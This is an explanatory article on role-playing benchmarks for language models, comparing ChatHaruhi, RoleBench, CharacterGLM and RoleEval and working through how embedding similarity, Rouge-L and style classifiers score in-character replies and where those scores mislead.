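# Role-playing benchmarks for language models and what they measure

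## Characters, professions and the four benchmarks

In research on language models, role-playing means having a model reply as a particular person, or kind of person, would. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. A chatbot answers as a polite assistant by default, but a user can tell it to answer as Sherlock Holmes or a doctor. A role-playing benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring how convincingly a model plays such roles, so that people can compare models.

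*RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model plays Dr. Hannibal Lecter, the well-mannered murderer of *The Silence of the Lambs*, and is asked for the length of a list containing an apple, a banana and a cherry. The reply opens with "Three, my dear", goes through the fruits, and closes with "Quite the charming little selection of fruits, isn't it?" The count is right and the manner is a fair imitation of Lecter, but nothing in the reply depends on the facts of his life. A model that had never come across the character could have written it after reading that he is courteous and faintly menacing. Speaking style, which is the vocabulary, catchphrases, tone and sentence patterns typical of a role, should therefore be distinguished from role knowledge, which is the facts about a character's attributes, relationships and experiences.

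Ordinary chatbot tests reward helpfulness, which can be the wrong goal in role-playing. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a model that plays the user's enemy and performs the role worse the more it helps.

### How a model gets its role

The simplest way to make a model play a character is a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that applies to all of it. Li, Leng and colleagues (2023), in *ChatHaruhi*, reproduce a template that many people were giving to ChatGPT at the time. It names a character and a series, and tells the model to use that character's "tone, manner and vocabulary", to write no explanations, and to know everything the character knows. Li and colleagues object that this relies entirely on what the model remembers of the series. The instruction to know everything is also too vague to stop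 the model from inventing facts, and the model's own habits of speech still show through.

A profile is text that tells the model about a role beyond its name, such as the role's history, traits, relationships and typical phrases. *CharacterGLM* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides a profile's contents into attributes and behaviours. Attributes include identity, interests, viewpoints, experiences, achievements and social relationships, and mostly affect what the character talks about. Behaviours include catchphrases, dialect and a gentle or cold temperament, and affect how the character talks. Wang and colleagues use "profile" more broadly to include dialogue from film and television scripts. Testers can also check replies against the profile. If an ancient poet discusses smartphones, the reply conflicts with the profile and counts as out of character.

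A whole script is usually too long to put in a prompt, so a retrieval system stores the character's scenes, searches them each time the user asks something, and adds the scenes closest to the question to the prompt. This gives the model samples of the character's speech, on a related subject if the search went well.

Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt. Developers train an existing model further on sample dialogues, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The prompt can then be shorter. But fine-tuning needs a lot of dialogue, and a minor character may have only a few dozen lines in the original work. Li and colleagues used other language models to write additional dialogue for such characters.

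It is therefore a little misleading to speak of a model's score. If two teams test the same model with different profiles, one with retrieval and one without, they are comparing two whole set-ups.

Tests also differ in how long each conversation lasts. In a single-turn test, the model answers one message and then starts afresh with the next item. In a multi-turn test, each reply has to fit the ones before it. Some failures can only occur in multi-turn tests, such as the character contradicting what it said earlier, repeating itself, or reverting to the assistant's voice. Wang and colleagues list their use of only single-turn questions as a limitation of their work.

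### Three kinds of role

A role, then, is whatever a model is asked to play, and the roles in these tests fall into three kinds. One is a profession or type, such as a programmer, a writer or an overbearing boss. Another is an invented person, whom the model can know only from a profile. The last is a named character: a specific individual, real or fictional, whom the model may know from its training text. Leonardo da Vinci is a named character in this sense just as Harry Potter is. (Asking a model to act as a computer terminal or a board game is a separate task, with its own ways of going wrong.)

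What counts as a good reply depends on the kind of role. When a model plays "a doctor", a rater can judge only whether the reply is plausible or the medicine is sound, because there is no particular doctor to be faithful to. When the model plays an invented person, the profile is the only source, so a reply that contradicts the profile is wrong, but the model may make up anything left open there.

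Named characters appeal to benchmark builders in large part because a tester can compare the model's reply with a line from the script or a fact from an encyclopedia. But the model may have been trained on the same sources. A good imitation of Sheldon Cooper, the physicist in the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, may depend more on memory than on skill at playing a role from a description, and the same model could do badly with a character that wasn't in its training data.

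Papers do not always define these categories the same way. Chen and colleagues separate "persona-based" from "character-based" role-playing by the amount of personal background in the data, and treat persona-based role-playing as a special case of character-based role-playing. Zhou and colleagues use "character" for every role, including historical figures, people from films and games, roommates, pets, and the stock lovers of romantic fiction.

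### From PersonaChat to named characters

Programs played professions before they played characters. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by searching the user's messages for keywords and filling in sentence templates. Several of the 2023 papers trace role-playing back to it.

The more direct ancestor of these benchmarks is PersonaChat, a dataset of small talk. Chatbots of the 2010s learned from the conversations of many different people, so they had no consistent personality. They also gave too many replies like "I don't know". To fix this, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues built PersonaChat, which they described in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018). They paid online workers to write 1,155 profiles of invented people, each at least five sentences long. One of these people likes to ski, has been to Mexico four times this year and hates Mexican food.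 Other workers then talked in pairs, each playing a randomly assigned profile, with instructions to get to know each other. They produced 10,907 dialogues.

Zhang and colleagues worried from the start that a model could look consistent by repeating words from its profile without understanding them. They therefore had another group of workers rewrite every profile in different words, so that "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan".

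The PersonaChat tests are about the next line of a conversation. In one of them, the model is given the dialogue so far and has to pick the line the human actually wrote from twenty candidates. The other nineteen are random lines from other dialogues. The human's line is the reference answer, the stored text with which a tester compares a model's reply. Two of the four 2023 works also use reference answers, and they have the same weakness, because a reference answer records only one of the many good ways a conversation can continue.

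PersonaChat's profiles contain almost no information about how a person talks, and the people they describe are unknown outside the dataset. Shen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *RoleEval*, criticize such personas, and professions too, for lacking the complexity of real individuals. They add that knowledge of real people should help a model play even imaginary ones, as an actor needs to know the world to be believable in fiction. The analogy is reasonable, but they offer no experiment to support the claim.

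Meanwhile, talking to characters had become popular with the public. Character.AI, a company that two former Google engineers founded in 2021, opened its service to everyone in September 2022. Its users wrote descriptions of characters, many of them from fiction or public life, and published them for others to chat with. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026), and the platform is to continue under a new owner (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). After ChatGPT was released, role-playing no longer needed a special service. According to *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), users could now get a model to imitate a style with one sentence, such as "You are now a British nobleman", but keeping the character steady over a long conversation remained hard.

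Researchers could use Character.AI but could not examine its model. Zhou and colleagues cite this as a reason for building an open one. Wang and colleagues found no way to query the service automatically, so they entered 500 test instructions on the website by hand to include it in their comparison. By the summer of 2023, role-playing with language models was popular and Character.AI was a leading product, but there was no agreed way to measure how well any model role-played.

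### The four works of 2023

Four attempts followed between August and December, all with Chinese as a test language.

ChatHaruhi grew out of a volunteer study group and is named after its first character, the anime schoolgirl Haruhi Suzumiya. It combines a system prompt with retrieval from scripts and novels. To test it, Li and colleagues give the model the line just before one of the character's speeches and ask it to produce the speech. They score the reply by its embedding similarity to the original speech. A program converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close the two lists are.

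RoleLLM is a method, and RoleBench is its dataset of questions and in-character replies. RoleGPT is OpenAI's GPT-4 with a system prompt and retrieved dialogue. RoleLLaMA and RoleGLM are smaller open models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on RoleBench. The main automatic score is Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

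CharacterGLM is a family of Chinese models with 6 to 66 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues trained it on dialogues between paired workers, along with other material, and tested it by having people talk to it at length. RoleEval is a multiple-choice exam about famous people and fictional characters, and involves no conversation.

| Work | Date | Languages | Characters | What the model must produce | Who or what scores it |
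|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatHaruhi | August 2023 | Chinese, English | 32, of which 27 in the test | The character's next speech in a scene from the original work | A program, by embedding similarity to the original speech; a study with human raters was still in progress |
| RoleLLM (RoleBench) | October 2023 | English, Chinese | 95 English, 5 Chinese | One reply to one instruction or question | A program, by Rouge-L against stored replies; GPT-4; three graduate students |
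| CharacterGLM | November 2023 | Chinese | 250 in the released data, 20 in the main rating test | Its side of a conversation of at least 20 turns | Ten human annotators |
| RoleEval | December 2023 | Chinese, English | 300 | A choice among four options, for each of 6,000 questions | An answer key |

CharacterGLM's 250 characters are those in the dialogues that Zhou and colleagues released. For the main rating test, each of the ten annotators instead set up two characters and tried them on every model. ChatHaruhi's 32 characters include one man twice, a hero from the novelist Jin Yong who changes his name after learning his true origins. Li and colleagues kept him as two characters to see whether they would answer the same question differently.

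RoleEval, RoleLLM, ChatHaruhi and CharacterGLM are different kinds of work, although people often list them together as benchmarks. RoleEval is a fixed test, so anyone can give the same questions to a new model and compare its results with earlier ones. RoleLLM is a method with a dataset for both training and testing. GPT models wrote its in-character reference answers, so a model that matches them is matching GPT's portrayal of the character. ChatHaruhi and CharacterGLM are systems published with data and an evaluation procedure. Anyone who repeats the CharacterGLM procedure will have different annotators, characters and conversations, and is unlikely to get the same numbers. The table of datasets in the survey by Chen and colleagues marks RoleEval as for testing only and the other three as for both training and testing.

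The teams behind ChatHaruhi, RoleLLM and CharacterGLM each built one of the systems they evaluated. That is normal in this field and no sign of bad faith, but a team tends to measure what it has worked to improve. Shen and colleagues had no system of their own to promote, but they never ask a model to play anyone. Their prompt introduces multiple-choice questions about celebrities or game characters, and the model picks an option.

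A high score shows something different about a model on each of the four benchmarks. A model can do well on one by writing a line close in meaning to a scriptwriter's, on another by using the same strings of words as GPT-4, on a third by pleasing ten annotators over a long chat, and on the last by knowing facts, such as that Donald Trump completed a Hyatt hotel before investing in a football team.

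## Comparing a reply with the original script

A tester who wants to know how Sheldon Cooper would answer a question can look up how he answered similar ones on television. ChatHaruhi gives the model some of these scenes as examples to imitate, and also uses the character's own lines as the reference answers in its test. Most of the test's problems come from using the scripts for both purposes.

### From a script to a reply

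Li and colleagues first had to turn films, television series and novels into scenes in which every line has a speaker. They found the script of the Chinese film *Let the Bullets Fly* online and split it by hand, and for *The Big Bang Theory* they used material that fans had posted. For Haruhi Suzumiya and Li Yunlong, a commander in a Chinese war drama, they took the words from speech recognition or existing subtitles and used a second program to identify the speakers by their voices. People then corrected the mistakes, often by watching the show again. For novels such as *Harry Potter*, they used a language model to record, sentence by sentence, who acted and what they said. Another program then cut the result into segments with few characters and little narration.

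The retrieval system searches these scenes by embedding similarity to the user's question. Li and colleagues write the model's task as

p(a | s_R, D(q, R), q)

where R is the role, q is the user's question and a is the reply. The system prompt for that role is s_R, and D(q, R) stands for the scenes that the search returned for that question. The whole expression is the probability of the reply a, given everything to the right of the bar. In a longer conversation the input also contains H, the dialogue so far, which goes between the scenes and the new question.

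Adding the scenes visibly changes the replies in the examples that Li and colleagues print. In one, Leonard asks his flatmate Sheldon what he thinks of geography. With only the system prompt, ChatGPT's reply is a textbook definition followed by a boast about mastering the subject. With the scenes added, its Sheldon calls borders arbitrary and excuses himself because it is time for his regular Chinese takeout order. ChatGLM2, a much smaller open model, replies as Leonard instead of Sheldon when it has only the system prompt. These are a few examples from three characters, so they can only illustrate the method.

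To fine-tune a small model, Li and colleagues added 31,974 simulated dialogues to the 22,752 original ones. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude wrote further questions for the characters, and the ChatHaruhi system answered them. The combined 54,726 dialogues cover 32 characters, with roughly 15,000 in English and the rest in Chinese. In the abstract, Li and colleagues describe all 54,000 as simulated, which doesn't match their breakdown.

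### Turning closeness into a number

Li and colleagues excluded five characters from the game *Genshin Impact* from the automatic test because they had too little continuous dialogue. For each of the remaining 27, they chose 30 scenes in which the character makes a long speech, for a total of 810 test items. In their notation, q is the line just before the speech, a is the model's reply, and â is the original speech.

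An embedding model from OpenAI, text-embedding-ada-002, supplies the list of numbers, or vector, for a and for â. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The dot product x · y is the sum of each number in x multiplied by the number in the same position in y. The length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

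Suppose each vector has only three numbers (a real one from this embedding model has 1,536). In the original speech, a proud character grudgingly accepts an invitation, and the speech's vector is (2, 1, 2). One model writes a flat, polite acceptance with the vector (2, 2, 1), and another writes a haughty refusal with the vector (−1, 2, 2). Each vector has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. The acceptance scores (4 + 2 + 2) / 9, or about 0.89, and the refusal scores only (−2 + 2 + 4) / 9, or about 0.44, even though a reader who knows the character might well prefer the refusal.

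It is also hard to judge a reply from its cosine similarity alone. A score of 0.8 would mean little unless the tester knew how a random line by the same character scores, or how a line by another character in the same scene does. Li and colleagues describe no such comparison.

### The missing results

In the abstract of their 2023 report, Li and colleagues write that automatic and human evaluations both show an improvement over baselines. But in the body they write that the quantitative experiments and the user study are still in progress, so ChatHaruhi contributes a procedure for measuring role-play but reports no scores.

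Later releases and follow-up projects did not fill the gap. The update log published with the *ChatHaruhi 2.0* software (Li and Mi, 2023) lists support for additional language models but no evaluation. By December 2023, a follow-up study had given personality tests to 32 chatbots built with the ChatHaruhi library and compared the results with how people see the characters, but it did not measure how closely replies matched the script. *HonkaiChat* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took its main design from ChatHaruhi but did not use ChatHaruhi's score. Instead, GPT-4o was shown the original lines and rated 200 replies on five qualities.

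*Test-Time-Matching* (Zhan, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rival system, comes closest to the missing user study. It compares Qwen-3-32B, an open model from 2025, with and without ChatHaruhi's method. Raters scored conversations with six characters from novels, including Hermione Granger and Elizabeth Bennet, from 0 to 10. For consistency with the character, five linguists gave 5.8 with the method and 5.4 without it, while twelve general raters gave 6.1 with it and 6.5 without it. Both groups rated the quality of the conversation slightly lower with the method. GPT-4.1 also rated the conversations and scored the ChatHaruhi version higher on every measure.

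The differences are small and may be noise, since each character had only one conversation per method. They give no sign of a large benefit, possibly because a 2025 model has already learned enough about Hermione in training that a few extra scenes add little.

### What the score rewards

If the 810 scores existed, a high average could come from good role-playing, but there would be at least two easier ways to get one.

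Because the embeddings represent meaning, a bland paraphrase of Sheldon's speech can score well with none of his vocabulary or condescension. Li and colleagues also set out to reproduce style, and they point out that an accurate imitation of Li Yunlong may look like poor dialogue because his language is crude. That is a good argument for rating style and quality separately, but their automatic test produces a single number.

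A model can also match the script by quoting it. ChatHaruhi's system prompt tells the model to reuse the character's original lines when a question relates to the story, and Li and colleagues observe that the model tends to do so when the question overlaps with the original text. Every question in the test comes from the original text. Quotation may be what makes the chatbot enjoyable for users who want to hear famous lines, but it doesn't show that the model can write new lines.

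The retrieval system may even give the model the correct answer. The test scenes come from D, the collection that the system searches, and Li and colleagues don't mention removing them before the test. If the scenes are still there, a search for q will very probably return the scene that contains q, with the correct answer directly below it. The fine-tuned models have a similar problem, because their training data includes the original dialogues.

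Removing the whole scene would take away too much context, because the model would have to predict a long speech from one line of dialogue when the speech might depend on everything before it. A fairer test would give the model the scene up to the speech and delete the rest from both the search collection and the training data. The model could still recall a famous script from its original training, which testers can check for by hiding the character's name.

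Some newer tests still use the original text, but less literally. *ArcANE* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a reply serves the same purpose as the original passage at that point in the character's story. The judge receives the passage as "an anchor, not a surface form". If the character stays silent in the original, the judge should count the silence as part of the reference. ChatHaruhi excludes such cases because it selects long speeches.

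*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) follows ChatHaruhi's procedure more closely. It replays real conversations turn by turn and compares the lines of a simulated user, a language model that plays the human side, with what the person wrote. Embedding distance is one of nine measures. Others cover length, punctuation and typing errors, so a model that gets the meaning right but the form wrong would still lose points.

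### Scoring style separately from meaning

Researchers have also built embeddings for style, typically by training on pairs of texts so that texts by the same author end up close together and texts by different authors end up far apart. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models, most of them embeddings of one type or the other, on 96 datasets. In one task, a model has to match texts by style while ignoring a decoy that shares only the topic. StyleDistance, a style embedding, succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 15% for a widely used general-purpose embedding.

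That supports the suspicion that ChatHaruhi's score would mostly miss style. But a tester has no obvious style embedding to use instead, because Rivera Soto and colleagues found none that was best at everything. LUAR was among the best at finding other texts by the same author but got only about 20% on the decoy task, so it seems to identify authors partly by what they talk about. The datasets are also in English and six other European languages, while most of ChatHaruhi's dialogues are in Chinese.

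In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, Zhu (2026) had a model rewrite neutral sentences in the voices of Chinese characters and scored each rewrite for meaning and style. A general-purpose embedding measures how much of the original meaning survives. For style, a classifier trained to tell the characters apart measures how close the rewrite is to the average of the target character's lines.

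An ordinary fine-tuned model scored 0.88 on meaning but 0.58 on style, and in one example it returned the sentence almost unchanged. GLM-4.7, a much larger model working from a prompt, had the opposite problem, scoring 0.96 on style and 0.61 on meaning. When asked to rewrite a remark about having no plans for the weekend as Zhongli, a character from *Genshin Impact*, it wrote about the power of rock, the study of alchemy and a contract with the land of Liyue. Zhu therefore counts the style score only if the meaning score is above 0.75, which lowers GLM-4.7's average to 0.19.

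Five annotators were more forgiving of the catchphrases and rated GLM-4.7's sentences slightly more natural than those of the other two systems they saw. Zhu attributes this to familiar vocabulary. It may also be that fans like hearing it, in which case the 0.75 cut-off penalises something users want.

### Asking a classifier who is speaking

A classifier removes the need for a reference answer to every question, because it learns from a person's real lines and then judges new ones on any subject. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) used this approach to test simulations of real officials in court hearings, school board meetings and a district council. They trained one classifier per speaker to separate that person's utterances from everyone else's. The classifier fool rate is the share of a model's utterances that this classifier accepts as the speaker's. Another classifier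 picks the speaker from the full list, and the speaker attribution accuracy is the share of the model's utterances it assigns to the intended person.

A bland remark can pass the first test because anyone might have made it, but it should do worse on the second. Fine-tuning the open model Qwen-2.5-72B on transcripts labelled with actions, such as proposing a motion, raised the fool rate from 0.36 to 0.61 and attribution accuracy from 0.15 to 0.33. So most of the fine-tuned model's utterances were believable as the target's, but only a third were distinctive enough for the classifier to name the right person. Merrill and Srivastava exclude from the main figures any speaker whom the classifier could not reliably recognise from real speech. The same check would make sense for fictional characters.

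Recognizing a fictional character's voice may take more than a single line. *Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2024) tested whether authorship models could match characters' lines from one chapter of a novel to the same characters' lines in other chapters. Across 28 English novels, one of the models, LUAR, ranked the right character above a randomly chosen other one 82% of the time. On single lines, all four models tested scored between 52% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The models were trained on other kinds of text, LUAR on Reddit posts, so one trained on fiction might do better.

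Still, most lines in a novel probably reveal little about who is speaking, so a style score for a single reply will be unreliable unless the character has very obvious habits. Pooling a model's replies would be better. ChatHaruhi's 30 replies per character might be enough, since Michel and colleagues found that LUAR kept improving as they gave it more lines, up to 50.

People also struggle to tell a single generated line from real ones. Zhan and colleagues hid a generated line among three real lines by the same character, chosen for similar content so that the subject would not reveal the answer. Participants identified lines from a plain Qwen-2.5 model 25% of the time, the same rate as guessing. They identified lines from the team's own system 15% of the time, so they picked a real line more often than they would have by guessing. But that system rewrites its replies using similar original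 lines, so some of its success may again come from borrowing.

Authorship tests have mostly dealt with ordinary writers, whom a model is unlikely to know from its training. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models a few samples of a person's writing and found that the models imitated news and email better than blogs and forum posts. Informal writing is closer to the way most characters talk, so this is discouraging for role-play from a short profile.

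Passing an authorship test also doesn't guarantee a good imitation. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence. In one study, GPT-4o imitated individual writers under several prompts but failed to fool established verification systems. In another, attacks designed to defeat such systems succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts. If developers train role-playing models to raise a classifier's score, they may get text that exploits the classifier's weaknesses.

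A more transparent option is to specify in the profile how often particular features of language should occur, then count them, as *Back in Style* (2026) does for simulated users. A tester can then see exactly which habit is missing without using a judge model. A small check against human preferences showed broad agreement where the differences were large and some exceptions where they were small. But a model can hit every target rate and still sound unnatural, and some profiles with different target rates produced very similar speech.

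## Scoring speaking style by word overlap

For RoleBench, Wang and colleagues had GPT models answer questions in character, then scored other models by how many words their replies share with those answers. This gave them far more questions than film scripts could. It also let them include requests that a chatbot playing a character may well get but that a test built on original dialogue can't cover, such as asking Abraham Lincoln to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, or Jack Sparrow to check whether a list of weights runs from heaviest to lightest.

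### Building RoleBench

Wang and colleagues started from 916 English and 24 Chinese scripts. They gave GPT-4 the titles of the English scripts and asked it to name the main characters and rate how recognisable each is from written words alone. They checked the top-rated characters by hand, had GPT-4 rate them again, and dropped anyone with fewer than 25 turns of dialogue. The remaining 95 English characters include Sherlock Holmes, Shrek, Queen Elizabeth I and HAL 9000. They picked the five Chinese characters, such as the Monkey King Sun Wukong, by hand.

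For the English characters, GPT-4 also wrote the profile's description and list of catchphrases, and members of the team verified them. Annotators had first checked GPT-4's knowledge of each character with basic questions. This was sensible because GPT-4 would be writing the answers, but it limited RoleBench to characters that GPT-4 could easily recognise and had good knowledge of.

The general questions are unrelated to any character. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,500 in English and 1,479 in Chinese from public chatbot training datasets, and RoleGPT answered them in character. Its system prompt contains the character's description and catchphrases, along with an instruction not to reveal that it is an AI. A keyword search finds the five exchanges in the character's dialogue most relevant to the question, and RoleGPT receives them as if they were earlier turns in the conversation. When GPT-4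 ranked three versions of the prompt, it put this one first 63.3% of the time. The version with the exchanges pasted into a single message came first 29.8% of the time, and the version without them 9.3%.

Questions about the characters themselves come from a procedure called Context-Instruct. GPT-3.5 reads either the character's description or a segment of the script, then writes questions to the character, with answers. It also rates its confidence in each question and gives a reason. It rates questions based on the description by whether they fit the fiction. Asking Iron Man about his life on Krypton gets a low rating, because Krypton is Superman's planet. It rates questions based on the script by whether someone who hasn't just read the segment would understand them. "Why are you angry about Spider-Man's behavior?" gets a low rating because that person couldn't tell which behavior is meant.

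GPT-3.5 produced at least 400 candidates per character. Wang and colleagues kept only those with the highest confidence, which removed 30%, and then discarded about 66% of the rest because they were too similar to other questions. They also deleted replies that broke off, refused to answer, or revealed that an AI had written them.

| Part of RoleBench | Questions | Samples | Writer of the in-character answers |
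|---|---|---|---|
| General, English | 1,500 | 140,225 | RoleGPT, using GPT-4 |
| General, Chinese | 1,479 | 7,384 | RoleGPT, using GPT-4 |
| Role-specific, English | 18,949 | 18,949 | GPT-3.5, through Context-Instruct |
| Role-specific, Chinese | 1,535 | 1,535 | GPT-3.5, through Context-Instruct |
| Total | 23,463 | 168,093 | |

The total of 168,093 samples is large mainly because almost every character answers every general question written in their language. Only 20,484 samples are role-specific, and about two thirds of those come from GPT-4's descriptions rather than the scripts.

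Expert annotators read 100 general and 100 role-specific samples to check their quality. They found that all the replies addressed the instruction, 84% reflected the role's speaking style and personality, and 77% also conveyed the style, personality and knowledge correctly and elegantly. The first standard is low. The annotators counted Lincoln's reply "The museum visited Alice" as addressing an instruction to reverse the words of "Alice visited the museum", although the reply is wrong.

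The annotators could also be generous about style. One reply that passed all their checks has Sheldon Cooper coping with change by "cultivating an openness to new experiences and perspectives", which seems unlike him. Even by their count, about one reference answer in six doesn't sound like the character, so a model that captures the voice better than GPT did on those questions will tend to lose points.

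### Rouge-L, worked through

Chin-Yew Lin introduced Rouge in 2004 to compare automatic summaries with stored ones. The shared series of words that Rouge-L depends on may have other words in between. If the longest such series has L words, the reply has n words and the reference answer has m words, then

P = L / n

R = L / m

Rouge-L = 100 × 2PR / (P + R) = 100 × 2L / (n + m)

P, the precision, is the share of the reply's words that belong to the series. R, the recall, is the share of the reference answer's words that belong to the series. Lin's general formula can give one more weight than the other. Wang and colleagues don't print a formula, and the one above is the common version, which weights P and R equally.

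RoleBench contains several replies that RoleGPT wrote as Hannibal Lecter to the question about the list of an apple, a banana and a cherry. Suppose the reference answer is this 13-word reply: "Ah, a simple task indeed. There are three items in your given list." The table compares it with a plain answer, made up for this example, and with three of RoleGPT's other replies.

| Reply | Words | Longest shared series | Rouge-L |
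|---|---|---|---|
| "There are three items in the list." (plain) | 7 | 6 | 60 |
| "Ah, the beauty of simplicity. There are three items in your list." | 12 | 8 | 64 |
| "Ah, the fruits of nature. There are three to be precise." | 11 | 4 | 33 |
| The longer reply that opens with "Three, my dear" | 22 | 2 | 11 |

The plain answer shares the word sequence "there are three items in list" with the reference answer, so P is 6/7, R is 6/13, and the score is 100 × 12/20, or 60. It sounds nothing like Lecter, yet it scores well above two of the three replies that GPT-4 wrote for him. The most Lecter-like reply, which includes "my dear" and a charming little selection of fruits, scores lowest because it is longer than the reference answer and shares only "three" and "list" with it. The one reply that beats the plain answer does so mainly because it phrases the count the same way as the reference answer.

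RoleBench has up to five reference answers for a general question, which ought to help. Wang and colleagues don't explain whether a reply's score is its best match or its average, but in this example the plain answer scores higher either way. Compared with the other three Lecter replies, it has a best match of 63 and an average of 48, while the reply about the fruits of nature has a best match of 52 and an average of 33.

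Some of this will even out over thousands of questions. A pirate's reference answers often contain "savvy" and "mate", so a model that uses these words will gain a little each time. Rouge-L can therefore separate a model that attempts the voice from one that doesn't. It is much less suited to ranking two models that both manage it, because it gives "savvy" no more weight than "the".

### The three scores

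Wang and colleagues calculate Rouge-L against three sets of reference answers. CUS (customized) contains RoleGPT's in-character answers to general questions and is meant to measure speaking style. RAW contains the plain answers to the same questions from the original collections and is meant to measure correctness. SPE (specific) contains the answers from Context-Instruct and is meant to measure role knowledge.

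The main English test uses 300 of the 1,500 general questions and up to 50 role-specific questions per character, all held out from training. RoleLLaMA-7B is LLaMA-7B, an open model from early 2023, fine-tuned on the rest. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA that other teams trained to follow instructions. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 and three graduate students preferred a model's reply to RoleGPT's.

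| Model | CUS | RAW | SPE | Preferred to RoleGPT by GPT-4 (%) | Preferred to RoleGPT by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoleGPT | 57.6 | 53.2 | 32.3 | | |
| Character.AI | 41.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 | 31.4 | 30.2 |
| RoleLLaMA-7B | 32.9 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 55.8 | 52.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 24.2 | 35.3 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 21.0 | 25.5 | 29.1 | 32.0 | 23.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, not fine-tuned | 12.9 | 12.3 | 25.5 | not given | not given |

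RoleLLaMA-7B, which is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on RoleBench, scores 20 points higher than the original model on CUS and 25 points higher on RAW. Alpaca's scores suggest that some of this gain comes from learning to answer questions at all.

The preferences fit CUS, the score for speaking style, less well. RoleGPT scores almost 25 points higher than RoleLLaMA-7B on CUS, but the students were about evenly split between them (with 500 test questions, 52% could easily be chance). Character.AI scores 9 points higher than RoleLLaMA-7B, but GPT-4 and the students both preferred it far less often. Vicuna scores lower than Alpaca, but GPT-4 and the students both preferred Vicuna.

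CUS could still be right. GPT-4 was prompted to favor a more distinctive speaking style and more knowledge of the role, and the students used the same method. A model could win by exaggerating the speaking style, or by doing well on the role-specific questions, which CUS leaves out. But if a 25-point lead in style can disappear when people read the replies, it shouldn't count for much. GPT-4 and the students don't always agree either. In the Chinese test, GPT-4 chose RoleGLM over RoleGPT 36.4% of the time, while the students did so 52.4% of the time.

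### Characters left out of the training

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of RoleLLaMA on 80 English characters and tested it on ten others, giving it only their descriptions and catchphrases. It scored 41.3 on CUS and 41.1 on RAW, far above LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning, which scored 13.2 and 12.3. On SPE it scored 25.7, barely more than the untuned model's 25.5 and less than Vicuna's 27.8. Wang and colleagues find this intuitive, since a model will be confused about a character it has never learned about. An appendix reports a higher SPE of 35.0 for new characters, possibly because that experiment used different questions.

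RoleLLaMA's most useful result is probably that it can pick up a voice from a short description, because users want to add their own characters. But it scores higher for both style and correctness on the new characters than on those in the main test, which is unlikely to be because it has better knowledge of the new ones. Because the data is split by character, the training set may include the same general questions answered by the other 80 characters, which would help with both scores. RoleLLaMA may also have learned how GPT-4 tends to word a short, jaunty answer for any character, and that wording raises CUS whichever character is speaking.

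### Answers written by a contestant

RoleGPT leads the table on CUS by a wide margin, but it also wrote the reference answers. According to the notes published with the data, rolellm's *RoleBench*, RoleGPT answered each general question six times for each character. Five of the answers became candidates for the reference answers, and the sixth was its entry in the test. Its CUS score of 57.6 therefore measures how often GPT-4 repeats its own wording when it gets the same prompt again.

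The 57.6 is quite useful as a measure of self-agreement. It is roughly what a model would score if it played every character just as GPT-4 did, which is well short of 100. The other models' scores would make more sense as distances from 57.6. But it isn't evidence that RoleGPT is good at speaking like Jack Sparrow, because a screenwriter from *Pirates of the Caribbean* would almost certainly score lower than RoleGPT on the same test.

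Wang and colleagues came close to that experiment when they trained a LLaMA model directly on conversations from the scripts. It scored 8.3 on CUS, less than LLaMA without fine-tuning, and they conclude that script data needs cleaning before it is used for training. The model's RAW score of 5.1 suggests it was indeed bad at answering questions. But a model that talks the way the characters do on screen is unlikely to match GPT-4's words, so its low CUS is only weak evidence about its style. A fairer test would take its reference answers from a source that isn't being tested, ideally several writers who know the character, and would report how well those writers match each other.

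On SPE, RoleLLaMA-7B instead scores higher than RoleGPT, 38.1 to 32.3. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that Context-Instruct gave the smaller model knowledge of its roles. But GPT-3.5 wrote both RoleLLaMA's training answers and the SPE reference answers, using the same procedure, so RoleLLaMA had thousands of examples of how the expected answers sound, while RoleGPT had none.

The test questions are also closely related to the training questions. For each character, Wang and colleagues tested on up to 50 of the questions their filters had removed, and the larger filter removed questions that resembled one it kept. They did this because the questions left after deduplication covered unrelated facts, and a model can't be expected to know facts it wasn't taught. This overlap makes SPE a reasonable check on whether RoleLLaMA learned its training material, but a poor way to compare its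 knowledge with GPT-4's.

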